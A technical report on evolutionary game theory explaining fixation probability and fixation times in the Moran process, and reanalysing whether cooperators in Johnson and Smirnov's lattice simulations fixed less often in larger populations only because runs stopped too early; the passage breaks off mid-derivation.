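# Fixation and slow spread: how long cooperators take to take over as populations grow

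## Strategies, takeover and the two ways of counting time

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how strategies spread through a population when the more successful ones leave more copies. A copy can be an offspring that inherits the strategy or a neighbour who imitates it, and largely the same mathematics covers both. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the idea into biology in the 1970s. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) explain in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that the traditional models assume a very large population, in which the share of each strategy follows a smooth curve. Real and simulated populations are finite, so chance affects who reproduces and who dies, and a strategy can vanish. *Fixation* is the state in which every member of the population uses the same strategy.

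Much of this work asks whether cooperators, who help others at a cost to themselves, can replace defectors, who do not. Researchers often run a simulation many times, stop each run after a set number of steps or generations (the *time horizon*), and count the runs in which cooperators have reached fixation. A run that stops while both strategies are still present is *unresolved* and is not counted as a fixation. In *Temporal assortment of cooperators in the spatial prisoner's dilemma*, Johnson and Smirnov (2021) simulated populations of 100, 225 and 400 organisms, and cooperators reached fixation least often in the largest. Cooperators may fare worse in large populations, or they may only need longer to take over. Telling these apart requires a precise model of takeover and some care about the unit of time.

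### The prisoner's dilemma

In the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players meet once and each either cooperates or defects. A cooperator pays a cost $c$ to give the other player a benefit $b$, with $b > c > 0$. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a cooperator | $b - c$ | $-c$ |
| Payoff to a defector | $b$ | $0$ |

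Whatever the partner does, a player gains $c$ by defecting. Yet two cooperators each earn $b - c$, while two defectors earn nothing.

Now put $N$ players in a population where everyone meets everyone else, and let $j$ of them be cooperators. A cooperator has $j-1$ other cooperators to meet and a defector has $j$, so the average payoffs are

$$\pi_C = \frac{b(j-1)}{N-1} - c, \qquad \pi_D = \frac{bj}{N-1}.$$

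The defector is ahead by $c + b/(N-1)$, which does not depend on $j$, so the gap is the same whether cooperators are rare or common. Selection in this population therefore always works against cooperators. For them to spread, a model has to add something that brings them together more often than chance would, as fixed neighbours can, or something that lowers defectors' later payoffs, as repeated play can.

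Payoffs affect evolution through *fitness*, which determines how likely a player is to reproduce. Traulsen and Hauert write it as $f = 1 - w + w\pi$, where $\pi$ is the player's payoff and $w$, between 0 and 1, is the *selection strength*. When $w = 0$, everyone has fitness 1 and the game makes no difference, and when $w = 1$, fitness equals payoff. Fitness must stay positive, which limits how large $w$ can be when payoffs can be negative, as a cooperator's can here.

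### One birth and one death at a time

The *Moran process*, which the statistician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958, is the standard model of reproduction in a population of constant size $N$. In each *step* one member reproduces and one dies. A member's chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness, and every member, including the parent, has a $1/N$ chance of dying. The offspring has its parent's strategy and replaces the member that died.

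The number of cooperators can therefore change by at most one per step. It rises only if a cooperator reproduces and a defector dies, and it falls only if a defector reproduces and a cooperator dies. Multiplying the two chances in each case gives

$$T_j^+ = \frac{j f_C}{j f_C + (N-j) f_D}\cdot\frac{N-j}{N}, \qquad T_j^- = \frac{(N-j) f_D}{j f_C + (N-j) f_D}\cdot\frac{j}{N}.$$

With the remaining probability, $1 - T_j^+ - T_j^-$, parent and casualty have the same strategy and nothing changes.

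With $N = 100$, $b = 3$, $c = 1$, $w = 0.1$ and 50 cooperators, the average payoffs are about 0.48 for cooperators and 1.52 for defectors, which gives fitnesses of about 0.95 and 1.05. In a thousand steps at this composition, about 237 would add a cooperator, 263 would remove one, and 500 would leave the number unchanged. The process is very noisy, and selection favours defectors only slightly. The size of this bias depends only on fitness, since the ratio $T_j^-/T_j^+$ equals $f_D/f_C$.

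### Why takeover is certain, and why that may not help

The states $j = 0$ and $j = N$ are traps, because once the last cooperator or the last defector has died, no parent is left to produce another. The process eventually reaches one of them with probability 1. From any mixed population, at most $N-1$ consecutive losses for one strategy would eliminate it, and each of those losses has a positive probability. So there is some $p > 0$, the same however long the process has already lasted, such that each block of $N-1$ steps that starts with a mixed population has at least a chance $p$ of reaching a trap. The chance that the population is still mixed after $k$ blocks is then at most $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows.

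The argument holds only without mutation. If offspring sometimes differed from their parents, a population of defectors could acquire a cooperator again, and neither an all-defector nor an all-cooperator population would be permanent. Chalub and Souza (2025) write in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* that, without mutation, the population becomes homogeneous "given enough time".

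Takeover can still take a very long time, because $p$ can be tiny. Some games reward whichever strategy is rare, so selection pushes the population back towards a mixture. In these games, Traulsen and Hauert report, the mean time to takeover grows exponentially with population size, and fixation "will practically never occur". For example, $N^2$ steps and $1.1^N$ steps are close at $N = 100$, at 10,000 and about 14,000, but at $N = 400$ the first is 160,000 and the second is a seventeen-digit number, more steps than any simulation runs. Brewster, Nowak and Tkadlec (2024) conclude in *Fixation times on directed graphs* that when takeover times are extremely long, the chance of eventual takeover is no longer the most useful number to report.

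Even where selection steadily favours cooperators, the end of a takeover is slow. Suppose cooperators are 10% fitter than defectors and 99 of the 100 members already cooperate. In a given step, the last defector disappears with probability 0.0099, and a second defector appears with probability 0.0090. The number of defectors stays the same in about 98 of every 100 steps. A population can therefore remain almost entirely cooperative for a long time before it reaches fixation.

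### One probability and two times

The *fixation probability* is the chance that a strategy eventually takes over from a stated starting number, with no limit on time. Write $\phi_j$ for the fixation probability of $j$ cooperators. After one step their number is $j-1$, $j$ or $j+1$, and $\phi_j$ is the average of the fixation probabilities at those three numbers, each weighted by the chance of getting there. Writing $\gamma_j$ for the ratio $T_j^-/T_j^+$ and collecting terms gives

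$$\phi_{j+1} - \phi_j = \gamma_j\,(\phi_j - \phi_{j-1}),$$

with $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_N = 1$. Traulsen and Hauert solve these equations by working with the differences between neighbouring values. Each difference is the previous one multiplied by $\gamma_j$, and all of them together must add up to 1. The result is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1 + \sum_{k=1}^{j-1}\prod_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i}{1 + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\prod_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i}.$$

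When the two strategies have equal fitness, every $\gamma_i$ is 1 and the formula reduces to $j/N$, so a single cooperator among 99 defectors has a one in a hundred chance of taking over. Selection is usually said to favour a newcomer's takeover if its fixation probability is above $1/N$.

Two averages describe how long the process takes. The *absorption time* is the mean number of steps until either strategy has taken over. The *fixation time* is the mean number of steps until a given strategy takes over, counting only the runs in which it does. Alcalde Cuesta, Guerberoff and Lozano Rojo (2026) use the same terms in *Absorption and fixation times for evolutionary processes on graphs*. Usage varies, though, and Traulsen and Hauert call the absorption time the "unconditional fixation time", so it helps to check which runs an author has averaged over.

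Every run ends in one of two ways, so the absorption time is a weighted average. If $t_j$ is the absorption time from $j$ cooperators, $t_j^C$ the fixation time of cooperators and $t_j^D$ that of defectors, then

$$t_j = \phi_j\, t_j^C + (1 - \phi_j)\, t_j^D.$$

The fixation time and the absorption time can differ greatly. Suppose a population of 100 contains one cooperator and both strategies have equal fitness. Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, show that the fixation time of a single newcomer is then $N(N-1)$, here 9,900 steps. The absorption time is $N\,(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N-1})$, or about 518 steps. It is much shorter because it averages over all runs, and in 99 runs out of 100 the cooperator's line dies out, after 423 steps on average. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives $0.01 \times 9{,}900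 + 0.99 \times 423 \approx 518$. Someone who stopped runs at 1,000 steps because the average run takes 518 would miss nearly every takeover by cooperators.

Traulsen and Hauert note that fixation times usually vary widely, especially in games where both strategies persist, so stopping simulations at the mean time can still leave many runs unresolved. Averaging only the runs that finish before the cutoff then underestimates the true mean fixation time, because it leaves out the slow runs.

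A long fixation time also does not show which strategy is favoured. Antal and Scheuring found that in any given game, a single cooperator among defectors and a single defector among cooperators take equally long to fix when they succeed, however much more often the favoured one succeeds. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) extends this result to any game between two strategies, at any selection strength, as long as the number of players using each strategy changes by at most one per step.

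### Steps and generations

A step replaces one member, whatever the size of the population. A *generation* is $N$ steps, so that each member is replaced once on average. (Only on average: in one generation about 37% of the original members escape death, and others' places change hands more than once.) A horizon fixed in steps therefore gets shorter in generations as the population grows:

$$\frac{10{,}000}{100} = 100, \qquad \frac{10{,}000}{225} \approx 44, \qquad \frac{10{,}000}{400} = 25.$$

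Johnson and Smirnov used these population sizes and stopped each run after 10,000 "generations". In their main set-up, only one organism dies and is replaced in each "generation", so this report calls them steps. The largest population therefore had a quarter as many steps per organism as the smallest.

The choice of unit also affects how steeply fixation time appears to grow with population size. *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (2012) gives the neutral fixation time of a single newcomer in a population of $N$ as $N^2 - N$ steps, or $N - 1$ generations. Growing the population from 100 members to 400 therefore multiplies the number of steps by about sixteen and the number of generations by about four. Biologists usually find generations the more natural unit, since more births and deaths happen in a larger population in the same amount of real time. Steps are more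 useful to someone paying for computation, because each step costs money.

A large number of steps can mislead because it may cover only a few generations. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (Knight, Palmer-Liyu and Hutton, 2026) applies the Moran process to people choosing which of two queues to try first, much as students choose which library floor to search first for a seat. Its example runs with 4 and 24 members ended in takeover. Ten runs with 10,000 members, starting from an even split, did not, and the share of one strategy settled near the mixture of about 56% that the theory for infinite populations predicts. Each of these ten runs lasted 50,000 steps, or five generations, which is too short for any takeover. Even if one strategy had stopped reproducing, its 5,000 users would have taken about nine generations on average to die out, because each step removes only one randomly chosen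 member. The evidence for coexistence is that the share moved to the predicted value and stayed there, and the absence of fixation in these runs adds nothing to it.

### Three things that can pass for success

A report that "cooperators did well" may be based on any of three quantities: the share of cooperators at some moment, averaged over runs; the fraction of runs in which cooperators have reached fixation by the horizon; or the fixation probability, which does not depend on a horizon. Here are ten invented runs, each with 400 members, 200 of them cooperators at the start.

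| Steps | Cooperators in each of the ten runs | Mean share | Runs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 in every run | 50% | 0 |
| 5,000 | 231, 318, 346, 267, 305, 362, 284, 329, 251, 307 | 75% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 318, 377, 391, 339, 366, 396, 352, 384, 327, 350 | 90% | 0 |

The mean share of cooperators rises from a half to nine tenths, and they gain in every run. But the fraction of runs that reach fixation stays at zero, so someone who recorded only fixations would count this experiment as a total failure of cooperation.

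The ten runs alone put no limits on the fixation probability. All ten are unresolved and could still go either way, so the eventual number of takeovers could be anything from none to ten. Assuming that the payoffs give cooperators a constant fitness advantage narrows this range a great deal. An advantage of 9% would produce roughly the rise in the table, and the formula for $\phi_j$ then puts the chance of takeover from 200 cooperators within one in a million of certainty. The fraction of runs fixed by the horizon can therefore be 0 even when the fixation probability is practically 1.

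The three quantities agree only once every run has resolved. Each run then contributes a share of either 0 or 1, so the mean share equals the fraction of runs fixed, and both estimate the fixation probability.

### Four readings of an unresolved run

Suppose the only fact on record is that a run with 400 members stopped with 300 cooperators. At least four histories fit it.

Cooperators may be spreading slowly, with selection favouring them but the run reaching its horizon before they had displaced the last hundred defectors. Or defectors may be spreading slowly. If the run began with 380 cooperators, for example, their number could have been falling and their share could still be high at the horizon. The starting number of cooperators therefore belongs in any report of the result.

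The count may also have reached 300 by *drift*, meaning chance births and deaths unaffected by payoffs. If the two strategies have equal fitness, the expected change is zero at every step, but the count in any single run still varies by chance. From a start of 200, the standard deviation of the count after 25 generations is about 69, so a run that ends at 300 would not be unusual.

The remaining possibility is lasting coexistence. Selection raises the number of cooperators when it is below about 300 and lowers it when it is above, so the population stays near that mixture until an improbable streak of births and deaths makes cooperators take over or die out. According to Chalub and Souza, one sign of such a long-lived mixture is that the fixation probability hardly varies over a wide range of starting shares, because the population first reaches the same mixture from any of them.

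These readings correspond to the four kinds of two-strategy game that Traulsen and Hauert distinguish. In the first, one strategy does better at every composition of the population, and it spreads. In a *coordination game*, each strategy does better when it is common, so cooperators spread from above some threshold share and defectors from below it. An unresolved run of this game is spreading slowly in one direction or the other, unless it is so near the threshold that chance determines the outcome. Equal payoffs give drift, and a *coexistence game*, in which each strategy does better when it is rare, gives the lasting mixture. Telling these games apart requires the path of the run, other starting numbers and other horizons, as well as the final count. A horizon ten times as long would settle most runs in which one strategy has a clear advantage, but it might change nothing in a large population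 playing a coexistence game.

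## A simulation in which larger populations fixed less often

Johnson and Smirnov's finding about population size was a by-product of a study of timing. Spinner dolphins, for example, herd prey together at night, and people who trade illegally choose their hours carefully. Johnson and Smirnov wanted to know whether choosing when to act could by itself help cooperators avoid defectors, so they gave simulated organisms that choice and let selection act on it.

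### The design

The organisms live on a lattice, a regular grid on which each has four neighbours. Each organism has a behaviour (cooperate or defect) and a time slot in which it acts. It plays the prisoner's dilemma once with each neighbour that uses the same slot and does not interact with the others, even those in adjacent slots. The cost $c$ is always 1. The benefit $b$ and the number of available slots $t$ each take every whole value from 1 to 10. Each of the hundred combinations is run seven times at each population size, which gives 700 runs per size and 2,100 for the lattice in all.

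In the main version, one randomly chosen organism dies after each round of play. A newcomer replaces it and adopts a strategy (a behaviour and a slot) with probability proportional to that strategy's payoffs. A run lasts 10,000 of these steps.

The article omits two details that affect how long a takeover takes: the starting mix of cooperators and defectors, and whether the newcomer's parent has to be a neighbour of the organism that died, as is usual in models of this type.

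Johnson and Smirnov also ran the model on small-world networks, in which most links are local and a few random ones act as shortcuts. Organisms there had between two and four neighbours on average. (A 2020 draft included a third kind of network, the scale-free kind, on which almost no run reached fixation.)

### Why time slots help cooperators

When $b = 2$, a defector that arrives in a slot full of cooperators earns 2 from each neighbour, while a cooperator there earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour and loses 1 to each defecting one. Defection therefore spreads within the slot, but defectors then meet each other more often and earn nothing from each other. In the other slots, cooperators still earn 1 from each other, and more and more newcomers copy them. With a single slot, cooperators have no other slot in which to keep earning while defection spreads.

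In one example run with 225 organisms and $b = 2$, defectors soon dominated when there was one slot. With five slots, cooperators came to dominate, and with ten they reached fixation and ended up spread over five of the slots. Johnson and Smirnov remark that defectors in a slot seemed to extinguish themselves as they multiplied.

Slots also thin out contact. If a fraction $p_s$ of the population uses slot $s$, and slots are scattered at random over the lattice, an organism with $k$ neighbours shares its slot with

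$$k^* = k\,(p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots + p_t^2)$$

of them on average. This number is smallest when the slots are equally full, and it then equals $k/t$. With four neighbours and five equally full slots it is 0.8. If half the population crowds into one slot and the rest spread evenly over the other four, it rises to 1.25.

The number matters because, under a rule that Ohtsuki and colleagues published in 2006, selection on a network favours cooperators when $b/c$ exceeds the average number of neighbours. On this lattice the rule would require a benefit above 4, but cooperators took over in 54.8% of runs with two or more slots and a benefit of 4 or less. One of the article's reviewers pointed out that these runs need not break the rule, because the relevant number of neighbours is $k^*$, which is lower than 4 when there is more than one slot.

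On the lattice, cooperators fixed in 31.4% of runs with one slot, 52.9% with two, 80% with five and 86.2% with ten. This rise could not continue indefinitely, because with as many slots as organisms, the organisms would hardly ever meet and would have almost no chance to cooperate. When the benefit $b$ was 1, two cooperators gained nothing from each other, and cooperators took over in only one anomalous case. With larger benefits, they took over in 81.1% of runs.

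Thinner contact may not fully explain the result. By the rule, halving the number of neighbours should help cooperators about as much as adding a second slot. On small-world networks, the second slot raised cooperator fixation from 37.2% to 56.7%, but going from four neighbours to two barely changed it (72.0% to 72.1%). This is weak evidence because the neighbour comparison combines results for all slot numbers, and with many slots $k^*$ is low regardless of $k$.

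### The results by population size

| Organisms | Runs in which cooperators fixed | Runs ending above three quarters cooperators | Mean step at which cooperators fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84.1% | about 85% | 1,709 |
| 225 | 79.0% | 85.7% | 3,386 |
| 400 | 55.9% | 84.4% | 3,502 |

The published article doesn't give the share of runs with 100 organisms, the smallest population size, that ended above three quarters. In their 2020 draft, Johnson and Smirnov give 85.1% for all lattice runs together. Since the shares for the other two sizes are known, the share for 100 organisms can be calculated as about 85%.

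Fixation fell by 28 percentage points between the smallest population and the largest. Johnson and Smirnov concluded that cooperators were growing more slowly, rather than that defectors were succeeding. In their view, cooperation still grows in larger populations but takes longer to reach everyone, so more runs stop before it does. They point out that cooperators held more than three quarters of the population about as often at 400 organisms as at 225, and that the runs that did fix took longer on average.

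The first reason is stronger than it may look, as the counts show. Of the 700 runs at each size, cooperators fixed in 589 with 100 organisms, 553 with 225 and 391 with 400. In about 7, 47 and 200 runs, respectively, they ended above three quarters of the population but had not fixed. So the largest population had 198 fewer fixations than the smallest, and about 193 more runs in which cooperators were far ahead when the simulation stopped, which accounts for nearly all the missing fixations. If defectors had been winning more often in large populations, the number of runs that ended with cooperators at or below three quarters should have grown, but it hardly changed (about 104, 100 and 109).

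Those 313 or so runs are harder to interpret. Defectors fixed in about 170 of them, or 8.1% of all lattice runs. The other 140 or so were unresolved, with three quarters cooperators or fewer, and could have been heading toward fixation of either type. The article does not break down defector fixations by population size, so defectors too may have taken over less often in the larger populations because the runs ended too soon.

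### The wait for the last defector

How long would a takeover last if everything went the cooperators' way? Suppose that every newcomer is a cooperator. The number of defectors can then never rise, and it falls whenever the organism that dies happens to be a defector. With $d$ defectors left among $N$ organisms, this has probability $d/N$ in each step. The chance that it first happens on step $s$ is

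$$\left(1 - \frac{d}{N}\right)^{s-1}\frac{d}{N},$$

and the mean wait is $N/d$ steps. One wait follows another until no defectors are left, so from a start of $D$ defectors the mean total is

$$\frac{N}{D} + \frac{N}{D-1} + \dots + \frac{N}{2} + \frac{N}{1} \approx N\,(\ln D + 0.58).$$

The last terms are the largest. Among 400 organisms, the first of 200 defectors takes 2 steps on average to disappear, the last takes 400, and the last ten together take about 1,170.

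This is the coupon collector's problem, in which someone who buys cards at random fills most of an album quickly and then waits a long time for the last few cards. Ottino-Loffler, Scott and Strogatz (2017), in *Evolutionary dynamics of incubation periods*, used the same sum for a harmful cell line that takes over healthy tissue, in the extreme case where only the invaders reproduce. They also simulated 5,000 cells, any of which could replace any other. The times to complete takeover had a long right tail, but the times to reach 90% did not, because the slow part comes after 90%.

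The replacement rule affects which part of a takeover is slow. In a version where payoffs affected who died but not who reproduced, Ottino-Loffler and colleagues found that the slow part came at the start, when there are few invaders to produce offspring. In Johnson and Smirnov's model, deaths are random, so the last defector is no more likely to die than anyone else, and the slow part comes at the end. *Fitness dependence of the fixation-time distribution for evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (2018) describes slow stretches at both ends of a takeover in the ordinary Moran process, with the one near fixation lasting longer.

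If half the organisms start as defectors, the sum gives these mean times.

| Organisms | Steps from 50% to 75% cooperators | Steps from 75% to 100% | Total | Total in generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68 | 382 | 450 | 4.5 |
| 225 | 155 | 1,038 | 1,190 | 5.3 |
| 400 | 276 | 2,075 | 2,350 | 5.9 |

The even start is an assumption, but changing it makes little difference. With 400 organisms, starting with 100 defectors gives 2,075 steps and starting with 300 gives about 2,510.

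In this best case, cooperators in the largest population reach three quarters in only about an eighth of the time they take to fix. Measured in generations, the time to reach three quarters is 0.7 at every population size, while the time to fixation grows with $N$. A simulation can therefore be too short for fixation but easily long enough for cooperators to reach three quarters, which fits the pattern in Johnson and Smirnov's results.

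Real takeovers on a lattice should take longer than these minimum times. If only a neighbour's offspring can replace an individual that dies, a defector surrounded by defectors is replaced by another defector, so cooperators can advance only at the edges. Kopfová and Tkadlec (2025), in *Colonization times in Moran process on graphs*, studied how one invader fills a network whose residents never reproduce. The number of steps grows roughly as $N \ln N$ when everyone is linked to everyone. They proved that it grows no faster than $N^2$ on networks where all members have the same number of neighbours, including lattices.

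The floor is also too short to explain the unresolved runs. Even at 400 organisms, the horizon is more than four times as long. The chance that a particular organism survives 10,000 random deaths is $(1 - 1/400)^{10{,}000}$, or about one in 75 billion, so with 200 defectors at the start, the chance that any survive is about three in a billion. If every newcomer had been a cooperator, all 700 runs would have fixed in time. Defectors must therefore have kept reproducing in the runs that did not fix.

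### Why the last defectors hold on

A lone defector among cooperators does well. With one time slot and $b = 10$, it earns 40 by exploiting four neighbours, while a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 36.

Now suppose that parents must be neighbours. The defector dies with probability $1/N$ in a step, and a cooperator is certain to replace it. One of its four neighbours dies with probability $4/N$, and the defector then competes for the empty place with three cooperators that earn 36 each. Its chance of winning is

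$$\frac{40}{40 + 3 \times 36} \approx 0.27.$$

When one defector remains, the number of defectors therefore rises with probability $1.08/N$ and falls with probability $1/N$. Even at the highest benefit in the study, the number is slightly more likely to rise to two than to fall to zero. With $b = 2$, the probability of a rise is $1.6/N$.

Defectors earn less when they are next to each other. Two adjacent defectors earn 30 each instead of 40, and the same calculation for that pair, again at $b = 10$, gives a chance of about $1.37/N$ of gaining a third defector and $1.44/N$ of losing one. So selection can favor cooperators overall and still give them almost no advantage over the last few defectors. Those defectors are then likely to take a long time to disappear, and random births and deaths determine how long.

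More slots would shorten this wait. A defector whose neighbours all act at other times earns nothing, so it leaves no offspring unless everyone around it also earns nothing. This may be partly why runs with many slots fixed more often within the horizon.

### What the mean times leave out

Johnson and Smirnov's second reason was that the mean time to fixation rose with population size, from 1,709 steps to 3,386 and then 3,502. These means leave out takeovers that would have finished after the cutoff. The largest population had the most runs that stopped with cooperators far ahead, so the means probably understate the slowdown.

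Measured in generations, the average takeover times even fall as the population grows, from 17.1 for 100 organisms to 15.0 for 225 and 8.8 for 400. It would be odd if cooperators took over a large population in half as many generations as a small one, since the floor rises from 4.5 to 5.9. The cutoff is a likelier explanation. It falls at 100 generations in the smallest population and at 25 in the largest, so only quick takeovers could count in the largest population. Successful runs took 1.5 times the floor on average at 400 organisms, compared with 3.8 times at 100.

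A rough correction is to assume that all the runs that stopped above three quarters would have ended in fixation by cooperators. Each would have needed more than 10,000 steps, so counting them as exactly 10,000 gives a minimum mean of about 1,800 steps for 100 organisms, 3,900 for 225 and 5,700 for 400. The gap between the two larger sizes grows from 116 steps in the published means to at least 1,800. If that assumption is right, the case for slower growth is considerably stronger than the published means suggest.

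These means are also hard to compare because each pools a hundred combinations of benefit and slots. At 400 organisms, the runs that finished in time probably come disproportionately from the combinations with high benefits and many slots, which suit cooperators best. At 100 organisms, the less favourable combinations had time to finish as well. Comparing fixation times at the same $b$ and $t$ would avoid this problem, but with seven runs per combination, each mean would be very noisy.

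### Slow spread or a lasting mixture

The correction assumed that cooperators who are far ahead will eventually take over, but lasting coexistence with a few defectors would produce much the same results.

If selection keeps the share of cooperators near 95%, a population of 100 has about 5 defectors and one of 400 has about 20. If the number of defectors fluctuates like a Poisson variable, which is only a rough guide, the chance of finding none at a given moment is $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, in the small population and $e^{-20}$, or two in a billion, in the large one. Over 100 generations the small population would quite often lose its last defector by accident, while the large one practically never would, however long the run. Fixation would therefore be frequent at 100 and rare at 400, with a high share of cooperators at both, as in the simulation.

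In this model, a defector earns most when it is rare, which could sustain such a mixture. Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that cooperators and defectors can persist together indefinitely on a grid where players copy their most successful neighbour. For one set of payoffs, the share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318 from most starting points, according to the textbook chapter *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid*. Nowak and May's game and copying rule differ from Johnson and Smirnov's, so their result shows only that a lattice can keep both strategies.

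Slow spread still seems the better guess for many of the 200 runs, though the final shares alone cannot confirm it. The runs lasted only 25 generations, and the calculations for the last defectors suggest that replacing them takes a long time even where cooperators are winning.

### Changing the update rule

If the runs were too short, more replacements per run should leave fewer runs unresolved. Johnson and Smirnov came close to testing this in a sensitivity analysis, where they repeated the simulations with *synchronous* updating, in which all organisms die and are replaced together. Ten thousand rounds then contain 10,000 full generations, or between one and four million replacements.

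They also tried choosing strategies by *pairwise comparison*, in which an organism looks at one random neighbour and copies its behaviour and slot if the neighbour has earned more. The table gives the outcomes for all population sizes together.

| Network | How strategies spread | Updating | Cooperators fixed | Defectors fixed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | In proportion to payoffs | One at a time | 73% | 8.1% | 18.9% |
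| Lattice | In proportion to payoffs | All at once | 61.6% | 32.2% | 6.1% |
| Lattice | Pairwise comparison | One at a time | 20.5% | 15.7% | 63.8% |
| Lattice | Pairwise comparison | All at once | 59.8% | 26% | 14.3% |
| Small-world | In proportion to payoffs | One at a time | 71.7% | 3.1% | 25.2% |
| Small-world | In proportion to payoffs | All at once | 75.8% | 21.4% | 2.9% |
| Small-world | Pairwise comparison | One at a time | 9% | 10% | 81% |
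| Small-world | Pairwise comparison | All at once | 26.7% | 12.6% | 60.6% |

From the first row to the second, unresolved runs drop from 18.9% to 6.1%, as the slow-growth reading predicts. But defectors also fix four times as often, so they might have won many of the unresolved runs if those had continued.

More time cannot be the whole cause, however. Fixation is permanent in this model, so letting the original runs continue could only have added to the 73% that cooperators had already won. With synchronous updating, cooperators won only 61.6%. Defectors won 32.2%, more than the 27.0% they would have reached by winning every unresolved run in the original simulation. With 2,100 runs in each row, these gaps are too large to be sampling error. Replacing everyone at once must itself have led defectors to win some runs that cooperators would otherwise have won.

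One plausible reason is that replacing all the organisms at once increases random fluctuations, so a small cluster of cooperators can disappear in a single round. When organisms die one at a time, more than a third of them survive a generation's worth of deaths, and payoffs are recalculated after every replacement.

On the small-world network, about 22 percentage points more of the runs resolved under synchronous updating, with defectors gaining 18 of those points and cooperators 4. If time were the only difference between the update rules, this would mean that most of the unresolved runs were heading for defection, which would count against Johnson and Smirnov. But the change of rule by itself helped defectors on the lattice, so these figures may not show that. Even so, the comparison doesn't support the slow-growth reading on the small-world network.

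In the 1990s, Huberman and Glance had shown in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* how much the update rule can matter even when the amount of time is the same. They placed one defector in the middle of a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators and used Nowak and May's copying rule. With synchronous updating, cooperators and defectors were still forming intricate patterns after 217 generations. They then updated one player at a time, choosing the interval so that a generation was equally long on average in both versions. In this second version, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations.

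Synchronous updating favoured cooperators in that model but defectors on Johnson and Smirnov's lattice, where replacement was in proportion to payoffs. So no general correction would turn a synchronous result into a forecast for an asynchronous run. A cleaner test would change only the time horizon, keeping the original rule and giving every population 100 generations, or 22,500 steps for 225 organisms and 40,000 for 400.

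Under the pairwise rule, even a much longer simulation might not reach fixation. Suppose the organisms occupy a 20 by 20 grid coloured like a chessboard, with those on black squares using one time slot and those on white squares another. No neighbours share a slot, so nobody plays and everyone earns zero. Since no one has a neighbour that earned more, no one ever copies, and any mixture of cooperators and defectors is permanent. The argument that takeover is certain without mutation fails here because the losses it relies on have zero probability.

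Johnson and Smirnov do not report how many runs ended in such a frozen state. But under pairwise comparison with synchronous updating, 60.6% of the small-world runs still contained both strategies after 10,000 full generations. In a well-mixed population of 400, a single newcomer with no advantage takes 399 generations on average to take over when it succeeds. Something probably keeps both strategies present in runs that last 25 times as long.

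## Cooperators with a steady advantage

The lattice results combine the effect of a short horizon with several other effects. The horizon's effect is easier to isolate in a population where anyone can replace anyone and cooperators are fitter than defectors by the same factor however common they are.

In the well-mixed, one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defectors have the steady advantage. Cooperators can gain one only through *assortment*, which means meeting other cooperators more often than they would by chance.

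### Where the advantage can come from

Cooney, Allen and Veller (2015), in *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process*, use a simple model that Alan Grafen proposed in 1979. With probability $\alpha$ a player meets someone who uses the same strategy, and otherwise it meets a random member of the population. If a share $x$ of the population cooperates, the average payoffs are

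$$\pi_C = \alpha(b-c) + (1-\alpha)(bx-c), \qquad \pi_D = (1-\alpha)\,bx.$$

Subtracting gives $\pi_C - \pi_D = \alpha b - c$. The share of cooperators drops out because both strategies receive the same amount of help from random meetings. Cooperators are therefore ahead at every share if $\alpha$ is above $c/b$ and behind if it is below. With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, this threshold is one third.

Cooney and colleagues, for example, describe a population of nests with one adult each. The young interact partly with nest-mates and partly with young from elsewhere, and a nest's next adult is nearly always one of its own young. Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of interactions that are between nest-mates. In a simple public goods game, each cooperator in a group of $n$ gives up $c$ to provide $b$ to every member, including itself. The gap is also constant in this game, at $b - c + (n-1)\alpha b$. If the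 benefits aren't additive, the gap can change with the share, and a single number for assortment no longer describes the situation.

The ratio of fitnesses can vary even when the gap in payoffs is constant. With $b = 3$, $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a cooperator's payoff is always half a unit higher than a defector's. Under the linear rule $f = 1 - w + w\pi$ with $w = 0.19$, cooperators are about 12% fitter when nearly everyone defects but 9% fitter when nearly everyone cooperates, because everyone then receives more help and half a unit makes a smaller proportional difference. Cooney and colleagues use $f = e^{w\pi}$, so the ratio is $e^{w(\alpha b - c)}$, or 1.10 here, whatever the share of cooperators.

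Here, $r$ is the fitness of cooperators divided by that of defectors. In Johnson and Smirnov's runs, $r$ varied because the assortment that neighbours and time slots provided changed as the strategies spread. The numbers below are for a constant $r = 1.1$.

### The exact fixation time

The number of cooperators changes by at most one per step, so a takeover that begins with one cooperator passes through every number from 1 to $N-1$. The fixation time is therefore the sum over $n$ of the mean number of steps a successful run spends with exactly $n$ cooperators.

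Let $q_0 = 1$ and $q_n = \gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_n$, where $\gamma_j = T_j^-/T_j^+$ as before. Split the sum of all the $q$'s at $n$:

$$L_n = q_0 + \dots + q_{n-1}, \qquad R_n = q_n + \dots + q_{N-1}.$$

Suppose there are $n$ cooperators now. The count can leave $n$ for good by rising to $n+1$ and going on to $N$ without coming back, or by falling to $n-1$ and going on to 0 without coming back. The reasoning behind the fixation probability, applied to the stretch above $n$ and the stretch below it, puts the chances of not coming back at $q_n/R_n$ and $q_{n-1}/L_n$. Since $T_n^- q_{n-1} = T_n^+ q_n$, the chance that the current step is the last one at $n$ is

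$$e_n = T_n^+\,q_n\left(\frac{1}{R_n} + \frac{1}{L_n}\right).$$

This chance is the same at every step spent at $n$, so the mean number of such steps is $1/e_n$, regardless of which way the run finally leaves. Adding these up gives

$$t = \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \frac{L_n R_n}{T_n^+\, q_n\, (L_n + R_n)}.$$

Antal and Scheuring reached the same formula by solving recursions for the mean exit times of a random walk. It is exact for any game between two strategies and any population size, provided that fitnesses are positive. With a constant $r$ it simplifies to

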